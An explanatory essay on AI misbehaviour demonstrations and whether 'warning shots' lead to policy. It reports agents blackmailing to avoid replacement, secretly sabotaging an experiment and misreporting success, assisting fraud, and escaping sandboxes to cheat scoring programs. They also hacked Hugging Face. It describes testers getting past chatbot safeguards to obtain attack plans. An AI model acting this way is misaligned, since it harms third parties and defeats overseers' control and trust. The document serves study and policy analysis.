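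Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. These figures come from repeated runs of one scenario, so they do not estimate how often an AI assistant in a real office would blackmail anyone. Anthropic's main claim was that the behaviour was not limited to its own model. Fortune also reported that Anthropic considered the lethal scenario "extremely contrived", but a figure like 96 percent is much easier to repeat than that caveat.

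### Contrived, forced, acted or out of date

Critics of the blackmail study raised four objections, and later research has clarified most of them.

The most common objection was that the scenarios were artificial. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a LessWrong post written in response to the study, concedes that they took hundreds of attempts to develop and looked little like ordinary use. It argues that the tests were meant to show that a behaviour can occur, and under what conditions, rather than how common it is. To estimate how likely the behaviour is, the post suggests timing how long skilled people take to provoke it. This defends the research well, but it is less convincing as a defence of the demonstration as a public signal, because most people who hear "96 percent" will think it measures how often the behaviour happens.

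Others objected that the researchers had forced the choice. The same post summarises one finding as what agents do "when given no alternative". If a test's designer closes off every harmless way for a model to reach its goal, a high rate of blackmail partly reflects the design. Still, a model could always accept its replacement, and even the models that blackmailed most often did not do so in a few runs.

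The third objection was that the models were only playing a part, and Anthropic's own researchers have since found evidence for this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suggest that the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AI characters usually do in the text it learned from, much of it science fiction. In a related test, misbehaviour became more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The team also trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, none of them about blackmail, and misbehaviour fell. In one experiment, training on such stories, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

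The critics therefore seem to have been partly right about the cause, but that does not make the behaviour harmless. An agent that plays a villain while connected to a real email account will send a real threat. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour mostly to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools.

Finally, the results soon went out of date. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had perfect scores on the test. *Narration-of-Thought (2026)* describes a rerun of two original scenarios on newer models. Every model refused to leak files to a competitor, and the blackmail runs ended either in refusals or in answers that hit a length limit while apparently heading towards a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

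A perfect score offers limited reassurance, because a company can train a model on situations that closely resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, and the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, it fell to about 3 percent. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training the model instead to give users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test by as much, with a small fraction of the text, and did better on the broader audits.

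An AI company can stop its model from showing a well-known failure in a test while leaving much of the underlying problem in place, even without intending to mislead anyone. Chemical companies had no similar way to make the ozone hole disappear from NASA's maps while they went on selling CFCs.

### Newer models, quieter failures

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in 14 recent models. They imagined situations in which an agent could plausibly do harm, had an automated auditor simulate them, and read the resulting transcripts. They found models that secretly changed code, helped with fraud, mislabelled data and coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers describe these cases as early warning signs and stress that none happened in the real world.

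In the sabotage scenario, an agent worked on a fictional research project at an AI company. Its files showed that it had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states, and that the project leader had overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's input data with a file of zeros. The experiment appeared to finish normally but had changed nothing, and Gemini reported success. It disclosed the swap only after the project leader asked whether anyone had made unreported changes.

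The team ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Nine of the eleven models besides Gemini interfered in at least a quarter of their runs and told the team what they had done.

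This design addresses some of the earlier criticism. The agent could have refused to take part, and the researchers published the transcripts so outsiders could judge the scenarios. They also point to a real case in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. But they warn against ranking models by these rates, because they searched hardest for failures in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate for another model may mean only that they had not found the right scenario.

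The old problem of models recognising tests also remains. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

In the fraud scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. In one run it sent 11 investors a notice with a final payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It then drafted a reassuring reply to an investor's question without mentioning a $35,000 payment to the founder, and later deleted that payment from a spreadsheet at his request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run it recognised the problem and declined to send the notice, and in a third it disobeyed the founder and warned the investors.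 A model that may either help with fraud or report it is a serious problem for any business that uses it, but this is harder to turn into a headline than blackmail.

### The government's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, tested whether chatbots would help malicious users, rather than whether they would act on aims of their own. Its investigators posed as such users and sought help from four of the most widely used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies.

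GAO ran the tests in spring 2026 and released the results on 18 November. Investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bombing meant to kill many people and two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid. The companies' safeguards responded in every case, for example by refusing requests, but the investigators got past them. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, each chatbot produced usable information about targets and methods in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the material through research, site visits and interviews with experts. It did not publish its prompts or identify which chatbot had produced which plan.

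The headlines were alarming, though ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) at least mentioned the safeguards. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) called the results shocking. GAO's own claims were more limited. It assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) noted that some maps were inaccurate and one proposed date did not match any scheduled event. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience.

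Anthropic raised the most important objection, that the test had no baseline. To know how much a chatbot helps an attacker, researchers need to compare people who use one with people who have only a search engine. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but argued that chatbots could turn it into a viable plan "within hours, rather than weeks or months". When Anthropic pressed the point, GAO replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, so it had not tested the comparison that made its finding most frightening.

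GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to compare the four products. One company told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had received harmless answers, another third had been refused, and most of the rest had been redirected to something safer. But "we got the nefarious information that we were after," Kevin Walsh of GAO said in an interview quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Whether testers can get such information at all is the right standard for security, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

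All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often, though the published report contains no independent check of this. Companies will probably be able to answer every demonstration by saying their products have improved. Testing a model, verifying the results and publishing them takes months, and by then the company has usually released another model and can say the problem affected only the old one.

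### Do demonstrations change minds?

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an experiment. The researchers mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, as a system that "thinks" or "decides", changes people's opinions of it. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they also gave one group alarming articles: excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of the blackmail study. After the researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension test, this group had 97 Americans without a background in computer science.

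The readers' views of AI's effect on society became less favourable. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not, a ratio called the Bayes factor. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The results on loss of control were inconclusive, although the articles emphasised that danger most.

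The first result is the most reliable because the participants answered the same question before and after reading. For the other two subjects, the questions changed. For example, participants said beforehand whether humans might come to rely on AI too much, and afterwards whether humans might be unable to turn it off. The new wording could have caused a change in the answers or hidden a real shift in opinion. The study also cannot separate the effect of the blackmail story from that of Hinton's warnings. It recorded opinions only within a single session, so it cannot show whether the effect lasted.

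In the main experiment, human-sounding language made little or no difference among the other 718 participants, who read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. This is relevant to critics who complain that a word like "blackmail" makes a program sound human. Readers seemed to respond more to what an article described than to its vocabulary, although none of the neutral articles was as dramatic as the blackmail story.

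The evidence about officials is weaker. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, responded to the GAO results by promising that one of its first hearings would cover AI risks and that the committee would prioritise legislation. Tom's Guide wrote that the report had "compelled" her to plan hearings, but she was already concerned enough to have asked GAO to do the work. The demonstration gave her evidence, publicity and a reason to act at a particular moment, which are valuable in politics, but her response doesn't show that it changed her mind or any other legislator's.

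### Films and scenarios

Campaigners also use fiction to show people dangers. The best-studied example is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. About 100 million Americans watched it in November 1983, but surveys before and after the broadcast found little change in opinions about nuclear weapons policy. Most viewers already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, so they learned little from the film. It may have had more effect on President Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Some people credit it with helping to turn him towards arms control. But his diary entry also endorsed deterrence, and he received a sobering briefing on American nuclear war plans that same autumn, so the film's influence is hard to isolate.

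*Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film made by the Future of Life Institute with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, shows swarms of tiny drones that identify and kill people. It was made to support a ban on such weapons, and critics said it ignored likely defences. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how automated AI research could lead to human extinction, with an alternative ending in which people keep control. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. He also worried that if the United States paused AI development, China might not.

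Fiction can portray a full-scale catastrophe, which no responsible researcher can stage, but it lacks the main strength of a demonstration, which is that a real system did something.

### Demonstrations on the six tests

Demonstrations are strongest on visibility. People can follow the blackmail story without a graph, and those who have seen films about rebellious computers already know the plot. In Ungar's terms, the story comes with a bridging metaphor. Walsh used one when he compared current AI to the stage before Skynet, the hostile computer system in *The Terminator*. But the resemblance to science fiction also makes the story easy to dismiss, and if Kutasov and colleagues are right, science fiction helped to cause the behaviour.

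Demonstrations also come before anyone has been harmed, although each result loses force as soon as a newer model appears. They are less useful as measurements. Researchers can count blackmail attempts precisely, but the count depends on the scenario they wrote. Companies can train models to pass a scenario that is reused, and nobody can compare results from a new scenario with last year's. The rates from 2025 and 2026 therefore do not form a trend the way Farman's ozone readings did.

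Most demonstrations are only weakly threatening to the public. For example, few people would identify with an executive who has a secret affair and controls an AI system's future. GAO's scenarios are more threatening, since anyone can imagine being in a crowded building or losing electricity. Most studies name the model and its developer, which makes it easier to attribute the behaviour, though GAO did not match its results to products. It is harder to establish why a model misbehaved, and the reason affects the remedy. Better training may fix a model that imitates villains but would not necessarily fix one that had learned to hide its aims.

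The connection to catastrophe is the weakest point. The blackmail study shows that a model can choose to harm people to avoid replacement, but not that it could escape control or resist being switched off. GAO's plans concerned kinds of attack that people have carried out without AI. A demonstration can show one step towards disaster, but the audience has to accept an argument about the remaining steps. If a system harmed people outside a laboratory, critics could not complain that researchers had staged it.

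## When does an accident lead to political action?

Some accidents lead to new policies within months, but many change very little. In 1986, governments agreed on two treaties within five months of the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. Covid-19 caused at least 15 million extra deaths, yet governments have done little to prevent the next pandemic. Research on such cases suggests that an accident seldom produces a policy by itself. More often, it briefly makes others willing to listen to people who already have a policy to propose.

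### Three streams and a window

Governments always face more problems than they have the attention and money to address (Signé 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy to find out why only some problems become priorities. Scholars still use the answer he published in 1984.

Kingdon pictured policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently of each other. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains the proposals that experts, officials and campaigners develop, often years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream covers who holds office, what interest groups want, and what politicians believe the public mood to be. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and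 favourable politics coincide. Even then, somebody has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do so "policy entrepreneurs". They spend time, energy and money promoting a solution and look for a problem to attach it to.

Officials learn about problems partly from indicators, such as the unemployment rate. Kingdon thought that indicators were rarely enough to get officials' attention and that problems usually "need a little push", such as a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or something that happens to a politician personally. METR's graph and the Keeling curve are both indicators, so his theory would predict that they usually need a push too.

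The loose concepts in Kingdon's theory make it easy to apply and hard to prove wrong. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis accept the criticism that researchers have used its vocabulary without agreeing on what the words mean. It is much easier to find three streams and a window behind a law that has already passed than to predict which problem will get the next law.

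### Focusing events

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, turned Kingdon's "push" into something researchers could study systematically. In his definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote in *During Disaster*, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and that harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or group of people. Officials and the public learn about the event at almost the same time. Birkland added the word "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will attract until afterwards.

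The definition helps explain why an air crash gets more political attention than road accidents, which kill far more people in total. The crash kills many people in one place on one day, so everyone hears about the same event at once.

Birkland found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) that most of the disasters he studied changed which issues dominated debate, and that interest groups then tried to widen or contain the discussion. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often and talked about oil spills in general. The environmental groups won, as the spill ended a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

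Birkland later decided that his original theory was too mechanical. He had assumed that a disaster makes the causes of a problem clearer, so officials learn from it and fix them. In a conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he argues that a large event soon becomes a symbol, and that people then give it whatever meaning suits their goals.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are his best example. The hijackers exploited two simple weaknesses: airport staff let them carry weapons aboard, and the cockpit doors did not keep them out. Congress addressed both, but the attacks also revived a wide range of older proposals on aviation security. The most immediate law was the Patriot Act, which gave the authorities wider powers to investigate and prosecute terrorism. Conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks began work more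 than a year later, after Congress had passed the main laws.

The pattern was similar after the Columbine school shooting in 1999. Commentators blamed guns, video games, music, careless parents and underfunded schools. Congress has little power over most of these, and it settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security. These cases suggest that laws passed after a disaster depend heavily on which proposals are ready and which the institution can pass, and only partly on the disaster's cause.

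### From Chernobyl to Covid

Writers on AI often use "warning shot" to mean an event, short of catastrophe, that people take as evidence of a much larger danger to come. A newsletter on AI governance compared several historical crises, including the ozone hole, to find out when such events lead to international agreements. It identified five conditions: an institution that can organise a response, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with reasons to cooperate, and a solution ready to use.

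Chernobyl fits the five conditions best. After the explosion on 26 April 1986, radioactive material spread across much of Europe. Soviet officials kept quiet until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. The delay exposed a specific gap in the law, because no treaty obliged a country to warn its neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could fill that gap quickly because it had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, staff who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. Governments agreed one convention on early notification of accidents and another on assistance. Both took less time than the treaty banning landmines, which took 14 months even though its supporters used an unusually fast procedure.

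Governments agreed to the conventions this quickly partly because the conventions required so little of them. Governments promised to warn and help each other, but neither convention set safety standards for reactors. Chernobyl therefore offers limited support for campaigners' hope that an AI accident will lead quickly to a strong treaty.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan had the same maximum rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was again in place to respond. Its members produced only a non-binding action plan, probably in part because the 1986 conventions had already covered the most obvious gap. Birkland also notes that countries drew different conclusions about nuclear power from the accident. A severe accident and a capable institution were therefore not enough to produce a new binding agreement.

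Covid-19 did far more damage than either nuclear accident, but it was not a typical focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues found that it fit Birkland's definition on harm but on little else. American officials had weeks of warning before the virus spread widely in their country, the harm was global, and health authorities knew about the outbreak before most of the public did. It still got more attention from Congress and the news than any other recent outbreak. Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for testing, treatment and economic support, but none was meant to prevent another pandemic.

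The researchers finished their analysis while the pandemic was still spreading, and they expected more ambitious reforms later. Some followed, including a pandemic agreement that members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. But the United States did not take part, the WHO has no direct power to enforce the agreement, and governments left the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens unresolved. The comparison of historical crises attributes much of this to politics, as governments competed for vaccines and the United States and China argued about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory.

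The table applies the five conditions to Chernobyl, Covid-19 and a possible AI accident.

| Condition | Chernobyl | Covid-19 | A serious AI accident now |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institution that can respond | The IAEA | The WHO | No body with similar expertise and authority |
| A clear cause | A Soviet reactor | Governments still dispute the origin | Often unclear whether the model, its developer or its user was responsible |
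| Harm across borders | Fallout over much of Europe | Almost every country | Depends on the accident |
| Reasons to cooperate | Strong pressure on a Soviet government that was becoming more open | Weakened by rivalry and competition for vaccines | Weakened by competition to lead in AI |
| A ready solution | Simple treaties that existing staff could draft | Partly | Many proposals, but no agreement between the major powers |

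These conditions seem sensible, but the comparison has only a handful of cases, and some conditions overlap. For instance, a clear cause makes cooperation easier, so it is hard to tell which of the two mattered more. The newsletter presents this as a rough map and warns against using it to make predictions. The comparison also covers only international agreements, which are harder to reach than national laws.

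### A pandemic made with AI help

A 2026 analysis by supporters of an immediate halt to advanced AI development sets a more demanding standard. They believe that AI much more intelligent than people would kill everyone, so they ask whether a warning shot would lead governments to restrain AI. They list eight criteria. The event must be likely, early enough to act on, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, and it must create hostility to further AI development, or "backlash". Supporters must also have a suitable policy ready.

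Suppose a man with some laboratory training uses an AI model to help him make a virus more contagious, then releases it, and five million people die within a year. People who talk about AI warning shots often imagine an event like this, and it does well on several of the criteria. It would be visceral and would surprise most people, although experts have warned about it for years. It seems plausible because AI models are widening the group of people who could make a dangerous pathogen and companies' safeguards are imperfect. It's hard to say how much AI widens that group without the kind of baseline that GAO's tests of chatbots lacked.

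The writers also count a pandemic as sudden, but the evidence from Covid suggests it is not. An outbreak takes weeks to become a pandemic, and the public would learn about the disease long before anyone could say whether AI had played a part. A pandemic might also come too late to help. Governments would be busy treating the sick and rescuing their economies, while AI companies could probably keep working.

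The biggest problem is attributing the outbreak to AI. Investigators would first have to show that the virus did not originate in nature. Scientists still have not settled where Covid-19 came from, or even where the 1918 influenza pandemic began. Investigators would then have to show that AI had made a real difference, and the virus might contain no sign of that.

The AI company's records could help, but only if the company had kept the conversations and cooperated with the police. It might have kept them only if its safety systems had flagged them as dangerous, and a system that failed to block the man might also have failed to flag him. The company would also have good reason to hide what had happened. The man could have spread his questions across several accounts and models, so that no single conversation looked alarming. A careful attacker would avoid the company's service and run a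 freely available model on his own computer. Police could still establish the link if they caught him and he had been careless enough to save his conversations.

Even if the police proved the link, a backlash against AI would be uncertain. Scientists would probably use AI to design vaccines, and politicians could reasonably argue that the country needed more of it. The most readily available policies would be about disease, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, which would reduce the danger from pathogens without restraining AI. The backlash criterion shows how much the test depends on its writers' views, since someone who thinks better pandemic defences are the right response would call the same outcome a success.

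A cyberattack on fuel or electricity supplies would be easier to attribute to AI. Investigators can sometimes tell from the speed of the work that an AI agent was involved, and AI companies have detected some attacks themselves. Such an attack could also affect people directly. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, shut its pipeline after criminals broke into its billing systems. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but few people outside the security world remember it. The Colonial attack seems to have drawn more attention because it disrupted ordinary life more.

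Cyberattacks have become familiar, so people may get used to worse ones gradually. AI companies can also answer each attack by saying that defenders need better AI. The writers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that leads to what they consider an adequate response, and that governments should not wait for one.

### An event needs an interpretation

Some critics think lists of criteria miss a more basic problem. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He was responding to people who said they would take deceptive AI seriously once they saw a harmless example of it. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so a sceptic can always call the event a minor bug. He considers the idea circular, because these people are saying that an event will convince them of a risk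 if it convinces them of a risk.

Branwen's example is Sydney, a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and threatened some users. The threats were funny because the chatbot obviously could not carry them out. Microsoft kept adjusting the system, people made memes and songs about Sydney, and each new outburst seemed less important than the last. He compares this to laughing at a small child who threatens to kill someone. Adults can laugh because nearly all children grow into people who would not kill anyone, but nobody has the same assurance about AI.

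He also points out that people can draw opposite lessons from the same near miss. Some take the Cold War's false alarms as evidence that nuclear war almost happened, while others conclude that the safeguards worked, since no war followed. Similarly, engineers' reports on industrial accidents usually list many earlier failures that staff had learned to ignore because nothing bad had followed.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, extends the objection to events in which people die. In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, she imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. News of the deaths would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that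 protected their clients. A bereaved family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have stopped following the story or would not believe it. Some might argue about whether hospitals should have kept those patients alive.

Elmore thinks a warning shot works only when people already know what such an event would mean, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning shot for her. She had studied what linguists and computer scientists believed about machines and language, so hearing a computer hold a conversation convinced her that AI more intelligent than people would arrive in her lifetime. She left her job and started the group within months. By contrast, when an Anthropic experiment produced behaviour that she says AI safety researchers had agreed would be a reason to stop development, the researchers argued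 about whether it counted.

Some evidence suggests that sceptics would be hard to persuade. According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a forum discussion, one study asked sceptics to imagine AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. They said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10 percent to 0.25 percent. One possible reason is that they expect the public to react so strongly that the larger danger would fall, although the person who cites the study doubts this because even a long pause in AI development would eventually end. People may also be wrong about how they would react to a disaster.

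Decades earlier, Kingdon similarly thought that symbols catch on when they express something people already vaguely sense, and that a focusing event needs other things to accompany it. But Branwen's argument goes too far if it implies that all events are equally open to interpretation. When radiation detectors went off in Sweden, nobody could plausibly deny for long that a reactor had failed. The objection is strongest for near misses and accidents with confusing causes. These probably include most of the AI accidents people imagine.

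Elmore recommends explaining the danger to people before anything happens, so that they recognise a warning when it comes. One reader of her post added that campaigners should also keep proposals ready, protect their credibility, and build relationships with officials before an opportunity for political action arises. This advice makes sense even if the accident never happens.

### The accidents nobody remembers

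Most arguments about warning shots draw on famous disasters, and this makes accidents look more influential than they are. Suppose 100 serious accidents happen and ten lead to important new laws. Eight of those ten become famous, partly because of the laws. Of the other 90, only four become famous. Someone who studies only the 12 famous accidents will find that two-thirds led to important new laws, although only one in ten of all the accidents did.

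The same problem affects the search for conditions that lead to political action. A strong institution may have been in place in every successful case, but this explains little if one was also in place for most of the forgotten accidents. Including Fukushima and Covid-19 helps, since both led to less action than campaigners wanted. But people remember them because they were enormous, so they don't represent the forgotten accidents.

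A fairer test would choose accidents without regard to their political consequences. DeLeo and colleagues came closer to this than most by examining 25 years of disease outbreaks, including small ones that most Americans never heard about. They measured attention by counting mentions in Congress and the New York Times, and found that it tended to rise with the number of cases, though not reliably for every disease. But they caution that even an event that dominates both Congress and the Times may not change policy.

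## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 change?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, without being told to, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The attack is the closest thing so far to a real test of whether an AI accident leads to political action. Nobody staged it, OpenAI admitted responsibility, and outside researchers read the agents' messages and written reasoning.

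Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI changed how it trained and tested its models. But the US government relied mainly on voluntary measures, and public opinion barely changed on a poll question asked before and after the attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, to help decide what safeguards they needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with fewer safeguards than its public products. Each agent worked on an isolated virtual computer and had to retrieve a hidden answer by attacking a piece of software. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but the agents seldom gave up on these. Of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other, 93 percent were among those 198.

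Agents had been getting around their isolation since the spring. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on an internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Over the following weeks, agents turned the service into a message board and shared ways of reaching the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know about the board. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had made a new board.

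Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which Greenblatt (2026) summarised the next day. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the new board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this cheating. From 11 July they ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked computers.

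The agents usually joined the attack to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the right answers but had got them by cheating, and they believed that the program would detect this and reject the answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the days they spent attacking another company brought "no improvement on evaluation score", as OpenAI put it. Some recognised that they might be breaking the rules. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for a solution.

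Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity only on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and nearly ten weeks after the first note. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told that Hugging Face already had. Axios (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

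OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, meaning that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can now evade technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Branwen's point that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation still applies, but here the company with the most to lose drew the conclusion. This interpretation also partly suited OpenAI, which added that many other companies' models would soon be as capable and so presented the incident as a problem for the whole industry as well as a failure of its own management.

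The independent evidence covers only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the outside analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators took no payment and had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. But they could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the planned repairs. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of the spring warnings and of the attack on the company's systems after 13 July.

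METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

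### Voluntary steps and binding ones

OpenAI responded the quickest. It quarantined the model that had led the attack, delayed training runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning. In late September it paused training of its latest models, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites (Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

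These decisions probably cost OpenAI money, which makes them better evidence of concern than a statement. But they weren't all responses to what happened in July. The September pause followed further incidents, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra rested on tests of that model. Even in August, OpenAI attributed its stricter safeguards partly to the growing abilities of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The company can also reverse any of these decisions without anyone else's approval.

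Governments were already paying attention to AI before the attack. On 3 June, Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) analysed a new presidential order. After the attack, the most prominent federal step was the White House accord of 29 September, in which six technology companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a responsible committee on each company's board. The accord's main weakness, as the headline of Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) indicates, is that the companies police themselves. It has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no penalty.

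In early October Trump also set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, a Turkish report, explains that the group adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes the report due in mid-February 2027. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main federal agency for defending civilian computer networks, had no part in the task force.

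The task force met on 12 November to discuss how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. Emil Michael, its vice chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. But the administration had not announced any requirement to report, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Voluntary reporting depended partly on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats, and Congress had extended that law only until early December. The treaty obliging countries to report nuclear accidents came five months after Chernobyl, but four months after the Hugging Face attack, Washington had not yet required AI companies to report safety incidents.

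Congress mostly investigated and wrote letters. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the breach (Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). The House was then in recess until November, which left little chance of quick legislation. On 18 November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged Clayton to set strong security standards for AI agents and speed up AI tools for defence. GAO published its chatbot tests the same day, and Senator Hassan then promised hearings in the new year.

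The clearest binding rule ahead was New York's RAISE Act, a state law that covers the most capable AI models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attack cannot have caused it, because Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* dates from April 2026, before the attack.

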